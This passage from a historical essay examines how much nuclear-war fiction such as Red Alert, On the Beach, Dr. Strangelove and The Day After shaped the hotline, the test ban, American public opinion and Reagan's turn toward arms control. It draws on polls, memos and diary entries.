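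Schlosser reports that a senior Defense Department official sent a copy of *Red Alert* to every member of a scientific advisory committee at the Pentagon. This shows that at least one official took the book seriously, but not that it affected anyone's decision. The scope of Kennedy's order is evidence against a strong influence. In the novel, the danger comes from an American general and his bombers. If the novel had driven the decision, SAC's bombers should have been among the first to get locks, but the order left out SAC's forces in the United States. As late as August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report.

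### Schelling, *Red Alert* and the hotline

The case that *Red Alert* influenced the hotline is stronger, because Schelling admired the novel and promoted the idea of a hotline. In his 1960 essay he wrote that the book was more thoughtful than "any nonfiction available on how war might start". He supposed that George had invented the crucial details about SAC. He thought the part most worth pondering was the climax, in which the American and Russian governments bargain at the last minute.

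Schelling used the story to argue that accidents cannot cause a war unless somebody decides to fight. A leader who receives a false alarm has little reason to attack at once unless striking first brings a great advantage. If it does, each side fears that the other is about to strike and knows that the other fears the same. Schelling therefore wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, so that neither government had to rush a decision to attack. This could mean spending more on weapons, and he warned that disarmament might make accidental war more likely if it left a country's forces vulnerable.

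He also wanted the two governments to be able to reassure each other quickly. After an accident, one could explain what had happened and ask the other "to sit still until the dust settles". The hotline had a similar purpose, although he doesn't propose a telephone line in the essay.

It is unclear when Schelling first proposed a hotline. Electrospaces (2012), a website about communications and intelligence, dates his proposal to 1958 and notes that *Red Alert*, published that year, featured a direct phone line. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a study for the US Army War College, dates it to 1961, when Schelling was working for the Defense Department. In Thacher's account, Schelling took the idea to Henry Owen, a planner at the State Department, who won over the head of the planning staff. Schelling may have had the idea before he read the novel if the 1958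 date is right, but by the 1961 date he had already praised the novel in print.

Schelling later credited *Red Alert* with making governments more aware of the value of direct communication. His testimony is some evidence of the novel's influence because he was well placed to know. But he was recalling events from long before, and Thacher mentions no novel in describing how the idea moved through the government.

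Others also called for a hotline. In March 1960, six months before Schelling's essay appeared, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev for a telephone line, open day and night with interpreters on hand, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers joined his letter-writing campaign, and Gorkin lobbied Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev, who all publicly endorsed the idea. Some State Department officials resisted because they did not want the president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the talks stalled because the Soviets would discuss it only as part of general disarmament.

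The Cuban missile crisis broke the deadlock that October. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and the Soviets resorted to announcing on public radio that they were withdrawing their missiles. The United States submitted a new working paper on 12 December, the Soviets accepted the idea of a hotline on 5 April 1963, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The *Saturday Evening Post* was serialising *Fail-Safe* during the crisis, but the leaders did not need the novel to show them the danger of slow messages because they had just experienced it themselves.

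Schelling partly predicted this in 1960, when he wrote that serious arms control might come only after an accident or false alarm had taken both countries to the brink of war, and that people should work out the ideas beforehand. The hotline was a much smaller step than the disarmament he had in mind, but it too was proposed before a crisis and agreed after it. *Red Alert* may have helped Schelling, and perhaps some officials, think about the last hours before a war. Without the novel there would still have been Gorkin's campaign, the American proposal of April 1962 and the crisis, so the two governments would probably have agreed on a hotline at about the same time.

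The hotline has lasted, with several changes of equipment, but it has not always calmed a crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two governments exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action, and Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

### How the strategists helped Kubrick

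For *Dr. Strangelove*, the documented influence runs from the experts to the film. Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005) quotes a press interview in which Schelling said that Kubrick read Schelling's discussion of *Red Alert* in London's *Observer* and asked George to write a screenplay. The two men then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other strategists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann. Long-range missiles were replacing bombers, which made the novel's plot less plausible. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. They decided it would take a madman in the Air Force. Schelling had hoped for a serious film, but he thought the comedy got the point across.

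Kubrick read more than fifty books and talked to a dozen experts for *Dr. Strangelove*, according to the article *Truth Is Stranger than Strangelove* (2004). His research helps explain why the film was so accurate, but those experts could not have learned much from watching it.

The films of 1964 did influence how people pictured the hotline. The real one was a pair of teletype links that ended in the Pentagon and carried 66 words a minute. Officials had ruled out speech partly because the language barrier could cause misunderstandings. But the president telephones Moscow in both *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, and Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* (2013) lists both films among the sources of the "red phone" myth. Nanz (2010), in *Communication in Crisis*, notes that even Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, described the 1967 hotline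 exchange in his memoirs as if Kosygin were waiting on the line. Nanz suggests that McNamara, who knew better, found the telephone version more thrilling.

### *On the Beach* and the test ban

Of the four stories, *On the Beach* has the strongest claim to have influenced the test ban, because in it fallout kills people who took no part in the war. But Americans were already afraid of fallout before Shute's novel came out. The historian Paul Boyer describes the scare in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). In 1954 American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, bringing illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and Adlai Stevenson raised the issue of testing in the 1956 presidential race.

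The campaign against testing grew at the same time as the novel's readership. Peace activists conceived the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and it announced itself that November with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to show up in wheat and milk. By late that year, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in effect. The film of *On the Beach* opened only in December, so it cannot have created this majority. The best-selling novel may have added to it, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the contaminated food.

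Eisenhower's officials nevertheless expected the film to influence people. On 4 December 1959 the State Department and the US Information Agency, which presented American policy abroad, issued guidance on how to answer it. They feared that the film's emotional appeal might lead audiences towards "radical solutions" instead of gradual disarmament with safeguards. They also objected to the ending, in which the Australians choose suicide over death from radiation, because they thought people would never give up like that, even in a nuclear war. At a cabinet meeting a week later, the civil defence director, Leo Hoegh, called the film "very harmful" because it left people hopeless and undermined his efforts to get them to prepare.

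These records are unusually good evidence that a government took a film seriously. But the officials were planning to defend their existing policy, and the documents contain no evidence that the film changed it. The treaty came almost four years later, under another president and after the Cuban crisis. It did little about the danger Shute had described, since a ban on tests above ground reduces fallout in peacetime but doesn't prevent a war.

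### Why people stopped worrying

The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1963, and public concern about nuclear war then fell quickly. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only twenty-five people came to the one in spring 1964.

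Boyer gives several reasons why public concern about nuclear war faded after the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty and improving relations with Moscow made war seem less likely. With tests underground and civil defence in decline, people had fewer reminders of the danger. Publicity for nuclear power made atomic energy seem more benign. Nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence was reassuring and hard for outsiders to debate. Boyer doubts that people had simply gone numb, as the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton suggested, because numbness does not explain why concern rose and fell at particular times.

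*Dr. Strangelove* drew large audiences in the middle of this decline in public concern. No poll isolates its effect, so it may have slowed the decline, but it didn't stop it. Boyer writes that novels, films and television programmes had "both fed and reflected" the culture's fears, and after 1963 they too became rare. Public concern therefore partly explains why there were so many such stories before 1963, and they cannot all be counted as a cause of it.

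Even when a film changes how people feel, the change may not last. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Immediately afterwards the students were more opposed to nuclear war. Boyer wonders whether they were like drivers who slow down after passing a terrible accident and speed up again as the memory fades.

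The arms race itself did not slow down. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before.

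## What The Day After did to public opinion

Public concern about nuclear war faded after the test ban treaty of 1963 but returned in the early 1980s. President Reagan increased military spending and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and some of his officials suggested that Americans could survive a nuclear war without much trouble. Thomas Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and earth, and said that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast the television film *The Day After*, in which hardly anyone survives a nuclear war.

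Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". This claim is easier to test than most because researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, and dozens of them questioned people before and after it.

### What the film showed

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for *The Day After* while Jimmy Carter was still president, after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, describes how Stoddard, the writer Edward Hume and the director Nicholas Meyer presented the film as apolitical. They went without the Defense Department's help because it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. They also dropped a reference to the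 Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. But none of Hume's listed sources supported the idea that a nuclear war would be easy to survive, and Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

The film is set in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and nearby Kansas City, where there are missile silos among the farms. For the first hour, a surgeon, a farming family preparing for a wedding and some airmen go about their lives while the news from Berlin gets worse. Then American missiles rise out of the fields, and everyone knows that Soviet ones will arrive in about half an hour. The attack lasts a few minutes. For the rest of the film, the survivors lose their hair, bury the dead and look for one another. Officials ask farmers to scrape off the contaminated topsoil and replant, and the farmers scoff. No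 character takes a position on nuclear weapons. A closing caption warns that a real attack would probably be worse.

About 46 per cent of American homes with a television watched *The Day After*, or 62 per cent of those watching anything at that hour. Estimates of the audience range from just over 80 million to more than 100 million, the figure given in GBH's *Forty Years After "The Day After"* (2023).

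### What Americans already thought

By then most of the public supported the nuclear freeze, a campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 a quarter of American voters took part in state and local ballots on the proposal, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nuking the Freeze* (1982). National polls that year put support as high as eight in ten, although about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to an agreement.

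Fear of war was also high before the film. TIME's *America's Fretful Mood* reported, nearly a year after Reagan took office, that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere within five years. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged many polls and found that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war peaked at about 40 per cent in 1982 and was about 39 per cent in 1983. That difference is too small to mean much, because the polls used different wordings and periods, but there is no sign that the film made war seem more likely.

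One polling firm asked the same question before and after the film, which allows a better comparison. In June 1983, 51 per cent of respondents worried "a lot" about nuclear war. In September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, 59 per cent did. On 8 December, less than three weeks after *The Day After*, the figure was 60 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came before the film was shown. The film could have caused a brief surge that had passed by December, but it had no lasting effect on this measure.

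### The contest over its meaning

Copies of the film leaked long before the broadcast. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) recounts how a publicist and anti-nuclear activists used an early cut to promote their cause, and how the backlash brought the film more press coverage than any Hollywood studio could have bought.

Freeze groups began planning for the broadcast in late summer. The Senate had recently defeated a freeze resolution, and the groups badly needed something to rally around. They organised viewing parties in homes, churches and colleges, trained local members to give interviews, and sent out kits with discussion questions. One group, Ground Zero, distributed 200,000 viewing guides, and ABC distributed half a million of its own. Janet Michaud, an organiser, said the network was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The campaigners took care to look like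 ordinary patriots, and one proposed using the American flag at events. In Lawrence, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil on the night of the broadcast. Another group licensed the telephone number 800-NUCLEAR, but ABC refused to run its advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

Conservatives complained that nobody had leaked the film to them. The evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. William Rusher, publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria" and called for a boycott of the advertisers.

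On 3 November 1983, Kevin Hopkins, a White House official who had just seen the film, wrote to Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese that it could have "a significant effect on public opinion". In the memo, titled *The Day After*, and an accompanying draft article, Hopkins (1983) advised the administration's allies not to attack ABC, mock the dialogue, complain of bias or quibble about how many people a war would kill, because viewers who had just watched a bride-to-be waste away from radiation would not care. He wanted conservatives to concede that nobody could win a nuclear war and then turn the argument to how to prevent one. He also drafted a five-minute address for Reagan to give just before the film, arguing that everything in the story could still happen under a nuclear freeze because thousands of warheads would remain.

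A more detailed plan followed on 9 November, with talking points for officials and friendly columnists, a digest of Reagan's arms control policies for the press, and a set of answers for military commanders around the world. Mid-level Pentagon officials were to be available to local talk shows. Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup*, adds that the administration worked with private conservative organisations while avoiding publicly attacking the film. According to Gizmodo, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary.

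As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC's live discussion programme, *Viewpoint*. He agreed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and said that American policy had rested on this for decades. He said the country kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them, and that Reagan wanted both sides to have fewer. When the host, Ted Koppel, asked what ordinary citizens could do, Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies. Koppel asked whether there was anything else, and Shultz replied that the policies had support outside the White House too.

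Callers to the White House that night heard much the same message. The script in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) first told them that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war, then asked whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The form had categories for people who opposed nuclear war and supported the president, people who opposed both, and people whom the film had frightened, but none for those who wanted a freeze. Someone who just wanted fewer weapons could easily be counted as a Reagan supporter, so the tallies can't be used to measure opinion.

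Hänni concludes that the campaign moved the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing it, where conservatives had stronger arguments. That judgment is about how people argued in public, and the surveys are better evidence of whether viewers changed their minds.

### Three before-and-after surveys

For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues conducted random national telephone polls before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found that the film did not transform views on nuclear war or defence, and that no new movement formed. The only surprising result was a gain for Reagan.

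In a study published in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film. According to the psychologist Susan Fiske's 1986 review, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, people thought more about nuclear war afterwards, especially the less educated, some of whom also worried more. Respondents became gloomier about the supply of food, shelter and medical care after an attack and about the chances of rebuilding the country, but their views on policy did not change.

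Schofield and Pavelchak (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same respondents again afterwards. Their answers had changed substantially. They thought about nuclear war more, considered themselves less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

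Schofield and Pavelchak presented their results as a correction to the polls that had found no effect, but most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Pollsters asked what the government should do, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked how people felt, what they expected and what they planned to do. A viewer could become more frightened of nuclear war without changing their opinion of the defence budget.

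Fiske's review supports this reading. More than a dozen studies and reports found no effect on policy preferences, whether they sampled a single classroom or the whole country, and whether they questioned people minutes or months after the film. Studies of attention and gloom mostly found an increase. Fiske found no effect on people's sense that they could influence matters of war and peace, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found a decline, so that decline is less certain than the rise in attention.

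### From intention to action

Intentions predict behaviour poorly. Fiske found that viewers contacted anti-nuclear groups and called a toll-free number, mostly to ask for information, but did not send large numbers of protests to the White House, Congress or newspapers. ABC received about 1,000 calls, mostly favourable, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers.

The panic commentators had predicted did not happen either. Kansas City Public Library's *Going Nuclear* reports that psychologists around the country took thousands of calls from scared or depressed viewers, but Overpeck writes that the hotlines stayed largely silent. Both may be right, since a few thousand calls from 80 million people would leave many hotlines quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a random telephone survey of parents the following night. Few children of any age had been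 very upset, though older children had been more upset than younger ones, presumably because they understood more of what the film implied.

The film gave viewers few ways to act on their fear. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could prevent it. Their opinions were only somewhat stronger than average. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war, but none of its characters prevents it, and Shultz's only suggestion was to trust the president. Fiske advised campaigners to pair frightening messages with an action that people could take and would expect to work.

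### Why people who had not watched changed too

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured occurred whether or not people had seen the film. The most likely reason is the publicity. Newspapers, magazines, schools and churches had been discussing the film for weeks, so even someone who watched another channel on 20 November would almost certainly have heard the debate. Feldman and Sigelman likewise found that people who had read about or discussed the film thought more about nuclear war.

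The publicity around *The Day After* makes the film's effect on public opinion hard to measure. A researcher would normally compare viewers with non-viewers and attribute the difference to the film. If the publicity affected both groups, that comparison captures only what the film added, not the effect of the wider controversy. Viewers also chose to watch, so they may already have differed from other people.

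Comparing everyone before and after the film has the opposite problem, because it includes the effects of other events. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan had told readers of *Parade* magazine that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet, a theory known as nuclear winter. The deployment of the Pershing missiles was also imminent. Either could have made people think more about nuclear war even without the film.

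The studies also began interviewing at different times. Crossen and colleagues began on the evening of the broadcast, after the publicity had already affected opinion, so they measured the effect of the film itself and perhaps of the discussion that followed. Schofield and Pavelchak began two weeks earlier and captured more of the publicity's effect, though perhaps not all of it, since the leaked copies had been circulating for months. These differences help explain why the household survey found more change than the polls taken on the night of the broadcast.

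### Why opinions on policy held steady

The simplest explanation is that many viewers already agreed with the freeze campaign, so support had little room to grow. Fiske reports that 77 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with few differences by age, sex, income or education.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the public was much more divided about defence spending, and those opinions did not change either. Fiske adds that people's political views come mostly from their social groups, their lasting values and major historical events, and that a single programme seldom changes them. The film also made no argument about policy. It showed that nuclear war would be terrible, which supporters and opponents of a freeze both believed.

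Viewers could therefore fit the film to the views they already had. A television news programme followed the Bartons, who supported a freeze, and the Levys, who supported deterrence. The Bartons thought the film would shake people out of their complacency. Gene Levy called it propaganda, part of a campaign "to stop Americans from defending themselves". Fiske argues that when people think more about an issue, their existing reactions usually grow stronger. The average opinion in a poll could stay the same even if people on both sides became more certain.

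In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series about life under Soviet occupation that Stoddard produced partly to answer complaints of bias. Adams again polled people before and after. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that before the series 45 per cent thought the United States spent too much on its military, 15 per cent too little and 39 per cent about the right amount. Among those who watched, the figures afterwards were 42, 15 and 42 per cent. Opinion barely changed, and it did not move towards the higher spending that the story might have encouraged. Since neither a film that alarmed conservatives nor a series that appealed to them changed views on defence, the failure of *The Day After* to do so probably had little to do with its politics.

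### The gain for Reagan

Crossen and colleagues describe the rise in support for Reagan as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, people's tendency to back their leader when the country seems to be in danger. The rise was small, but it went against what almost everyone had expected. It appeared between two polls taken on the same evening, so it cannot simply have continued the gradual progress that TIME had found Reagan making with the public on military matters after the freeze votes of 1982.

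The White House may have helped rally viewers behind Reagan. Its officials had spent weeks preparing to present the film as an argument for his policies, and Shultz made that argument on the same channel within minutes of the closing caption. But viewers could have rallied without any prompting. The film begins with a Soviet blockade of West Berlin, and someone who feared such a crisis might well have wanted a strong president. The surveys can't show whether the publicity campaign won Reagan any support, because they had no comparison group who saw the film but switched off before Shultz appeared.

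Hopkins and the freeze campaigners both wrongly expected a frightened public to demand a change in policy. Eisenhower's officials had feared a similar reaction when *On the Beach* opened in 1959.

### Later experiments and how long the effects lasted

Experiments avoid some of the problems with the 1983 evidence because researchers assign stories at random. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is set in frightening and usually oppressive societies. People who encountered these stories became more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it.

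The second result seems to contradict Schofield and Pavelchak, who found that people felt less able to help prevent a war. The type of story may explain the difference. The heroes of dystopian fiction often fight an unjust government, and readers see resistance achieve something. The characters in *The Day After* have nobody to fight, and the missiles are already in the air by the time they understand the danger. No study has directly compared the two kinds of story on this point, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Jones and Paris show that fiction can affect political attitudes, but a belief about when violence is justified differs from an opinion on missiles or treaties. Their experiments also lacked the weeks of argument that surrounded ABC's film.

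Most of the effects of *The Day After* on people's thinking did not last. Fiske found that nuclear war had faded from people's minds again after several weeks, while the emotional effects lasted at least two weeks. In one national poll on 8 December, 18 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's main concern, twice the average for the year, but 52 per cent named the economy. The arrival of missiles in Europe may partly explain the increase in concern about nuclear war.

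Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the effects of fictional narratives on people's beliefs increased over time. This need not conflict with the surveys of 1983, because a person can stop thinking about a film and still believe something learned from it. Viewers of *The Day After* may have kept a bleaker picture of what follows a nuclear attack. In 1982, 53 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, and by November 1985 the figure was 63 per cent. But Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter and a great deal of other bad news in the three years between those polls could also explain the rise.

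## Reagan, The Day After and the turn to arms control

Admirers of *The Day After* make their strongest claim about its effect on President Reagan. He watched a tape of the film on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. Three months later he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with the Soviet Union. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

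TIME introduced David Craig's *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War* (2023) as the story of how *The Day After* "changed President Reagan's mind about the threat of nuclear annihilation". Reagan did not write in his diary that the film changed his mind, though popular accounts often say he did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own |
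| January–February 1983 | Reagan approves an agenda for dealing with Moscow and meets the Soviet ambassador |
| March 1983 | Reagan gives the "evil empire" speech and announces a missile defence programme |
| September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007 |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | NATO holds the Able Archer exercise |
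| 14 November 1983 | The first American cruise missiles reach Britain |
| 18 November 1983 | Generals brief Reagan on the nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| Late November 1983 | Pershing II missiles reach West Germany and the Soviets walk out of talks on missiles in Europe |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives the speech on relations with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes office |
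| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

### What Reagan wrote at the time

Reagan saw *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of the Columbus Day holiday. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "powerfully done" and "very effective", and said it left him "greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not yet sold any of the 25 advertising slots and said he could see why. He could not tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

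People who credit the film with Reagan's turn to arms control usually quote his diary entry on how much it depressed him, but leave out what he wrote there about the deterrent. Intondi (2024), reviewing Craig's book *Apocalypse Television*, says Reagan wrote that he was "deeply affected", but those words are not in the entry. Reagan wrote that the film had upset him, and he took it as a reason to continue the policy he already had. He recorded no change of mind, though the film may have made him more afraid of nuclear war, and that fear could have influenced him later.

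Reagan mentioned the film again in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast. Shultz was to appear on ABC straight after it. Reagan considered the film "anti-nuke" propaganda, but wrote that the White House would "take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

Two other parts of the entry matter more for policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had briefed Reagan that day on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience". Reagan had asked for the plan in October 1981 and the chiefs had spent two years on it, so the film did not prompt the briefing. He had also talked with Shultz about gathering a few experts to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that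 someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. This passage is the closest he came that autumn to describing a new approach, and he did not connect it with the film.

Craig's essay, which Military History Now also published, contains a quotation that seems to make the connection. In it, Reagan calls the briefing "the most sobering experience" and says its sequence of events resembled the ABC movie in several ways. Only the phrase about the sobering experience comes from his diary. He compared the briefing to the film in his memoirs, *An American Life* (1990), seven years later and after he had signed the treaty. The comparison suggests that he pictured the war plan partly through the film, but that is different from saying that the film altered his policy.

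The director, Nicholas Meyer, said in a 2010 interview that another popular story was a myth. Reagan never sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the agreement with Gorbachev, he said, and the sentiment came from a friend's letter.

### The breakfast group and the January speech

On 16 November Reagan told Shultz and Robert McFarlane, his new national security adviser, to form a small, secret group to review relations with the Soviet Union. It met over breakfast at the State Department on 19 November, the day before the broadcast. The minutes in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes* (1983) show why the group's members wanted a new public statement.

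Shultz began by recounting that he and the American ambassador in Moscow had started meeting Soviet officials that spring. He had hoped these meetings would lead to talks between Reagan and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but the destruction of the Korean airliner had "derailed these plans". Vice President George H. W. Bush said people were uneasy because they thought the two governments were not communicating. Edwin Meese, Reagan's adviser, reported complaints that the president's rhetoric was excessive and that he was not serious about negotiating. Jack Matlock, the White House's specialist on the Soviet Union, said the administration needed a credible negotiating position to keep public and allied support. Shultz wanted an authoritative statement of policy and mentioned that somebody had already worked on a speech.

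Nobody in the minutes mentions *The Day After*. That is surprising if the film prompted the new approach, because Meese had received a memo about it two weeks earlier and Shultz was about to discuss it on national television. The minutes are a summary, so Matlock may have left out a passing remark, but he is less likely to have omitted the reason for the meeting.

Matlock drafted the speech. After one of the group's breakfasts, he advised McFarlane that Reagan should give it himself, preferably before Christmas, "to distance it a bit from the election year". He also wanted Reagan to explain that direct military confrontation had become less likely because the United States had repaired its defences and the Soviets knew it. That argument makes it unlikely that *The Day After* inspired him.

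Reagan finally delivered his *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* (1984) on 16 January. He noted that a European disarmament conference would open in Stockholm the next day, with both superpowers taking part. He called deterrence essential but said it was "not the beginning and end of our policy", and proposed regular high-level meetings and faster work on agreements to cut nuclear arsenals. The address became known as the "Ivan and Anya" speech, after two invented Soviet citizens Reagan imagined talking with an American couple.

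Reagan wrote in his diary that evening that he and his staff had written the speech to answer Soviet propaganda that he did not sincerely want peace or arms reductions, according to the State Department's *158. Editorial Note*. Matlock reports that aides to the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said Genscher danced for joy as he read the text. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the speech as propaganda that contained nothing new.

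### The case for a reversal

Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) made the January speech central to the history of the late Cold War. Fischer argues that Reagan began seeking better relations fifteen months before Gorbachev took office, when he suddenly started calling for dialogue and cooperation. Many people had assumed that Reagan abandoned his hard line because of Gorbachev's new ideas and agreeable personality.

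*American Foreign Relations*, an encyclopedia, summarises her explanation. Reagan had become increasingly aware that a confrontation with Moscow could escalate into nuclear war. The loss of the Korean airliner showed how a series of human errors could lead to disaster, and *The Day After* showed the result of a nuclear war. The Soviet alert during Able Archer showed how such a war might start.

Fischer's chronology is good evidence against giving Gorbachev all the credit, since he could not have caused a speech in January 1984. But the film is only one of the causes she proposes, and they all fell within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Even historians who accept that Reagan changed disagree about why. According to HuffPost's *Able Archer 83*, Nate Jones considers the exercise the most important event in Reagan's turn.

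Craig gives the film more prominence. He argues that watching it, together with the other events of that autumn, produced a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But he also says that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that his staff had concealed this for political reasons. If so, the film at most helped persuade Reagan to act on a belief he already held.

This version of the argument is more plausible than one based on a sudden conversion, and it fits the depression Reagan recorded in October. But it is harder to test, because a historian would need evidence that the film made Reagan more willing to take Shultz's advice or to overrule the officials who opposed talks. Reagan's diary entries from that autumn contain no such evidence.

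### What had already begun

Reagan had approved a policy of negotiation nine months before he saw *The Day After*. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents from the period, he signed a directive on 17 January 1983 that set out four subjects to pursue with Moscow: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries.

In February Shultz suggested that Reagan meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Reagan said "Great", although William Clark, the national security adviser, tried to prevent the meeting. Reagan and Dobrynin talked for about two hours and discussed a small group of Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow for five years because they wanted to emigrate. Over the following months the Soviet government let them leave, and Reagan kept his promise not to boast about it.

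Reagan was only sometimes conciliatory that year. In March, while these contacts continued, he called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. *American Foreign Relations* takes this mixture as evidence against a sudden reversal, since Reagan was responding to advisers who wanted different things. Fischer's supporters could fairly reply that private talks with an ambassador are a much smaller step than a worldwide televised offer, but the Soviet shooting down of the airliner explains part of the difference. CIA's *The Brink* describes another promising contact, a meeting between the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the retired American diplomat Averell Harriman, that also came to nothing after the attack. The breakfast group was largely resuming work that the disaster had interrupted.

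A change of personnel also helped. Clark left the White House for the Interior Department that October, within days of Reagan's viewing of the film, and McFarlane replaced him. Clark's departure did far more than the film to shift the balance among Reagan's advisers. Shultz, who favoured talking to the Soviets, also had a like-minded ally in Matlock, who had joined the staff earlier that year.

The main idea of the 1987 treaty dates from November 1981, when Reagan proposed the "zero option". Under this proposal, NATO would not deploy its new Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated its medium-range SS-20s. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who says most observers thought the offer was a way to stall arms control, because Moscow seemed certain to refuse. Whether or not Reagan was sincere, he made the offer two years before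 the film.

### What did not change

The missile deployments in Europe went ahead. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common, an air base in England, on 14 November 1983, five weeks after Reagan saw the film and six days before the broadcast. Pershing IIs followed in West Germany later that month, and the Soviet delegation then walked out of the INF talks in Geneva. If the film had changed Reagan's nuclear policy, postponing the deployments would have been the obvious step. His decision to go ahead does not prove that the film left him unmoved, since he might have feared that backing down would divide NATO or weaken his bargaining position, but it shows that his distress over the film did not outweigh those considerations.

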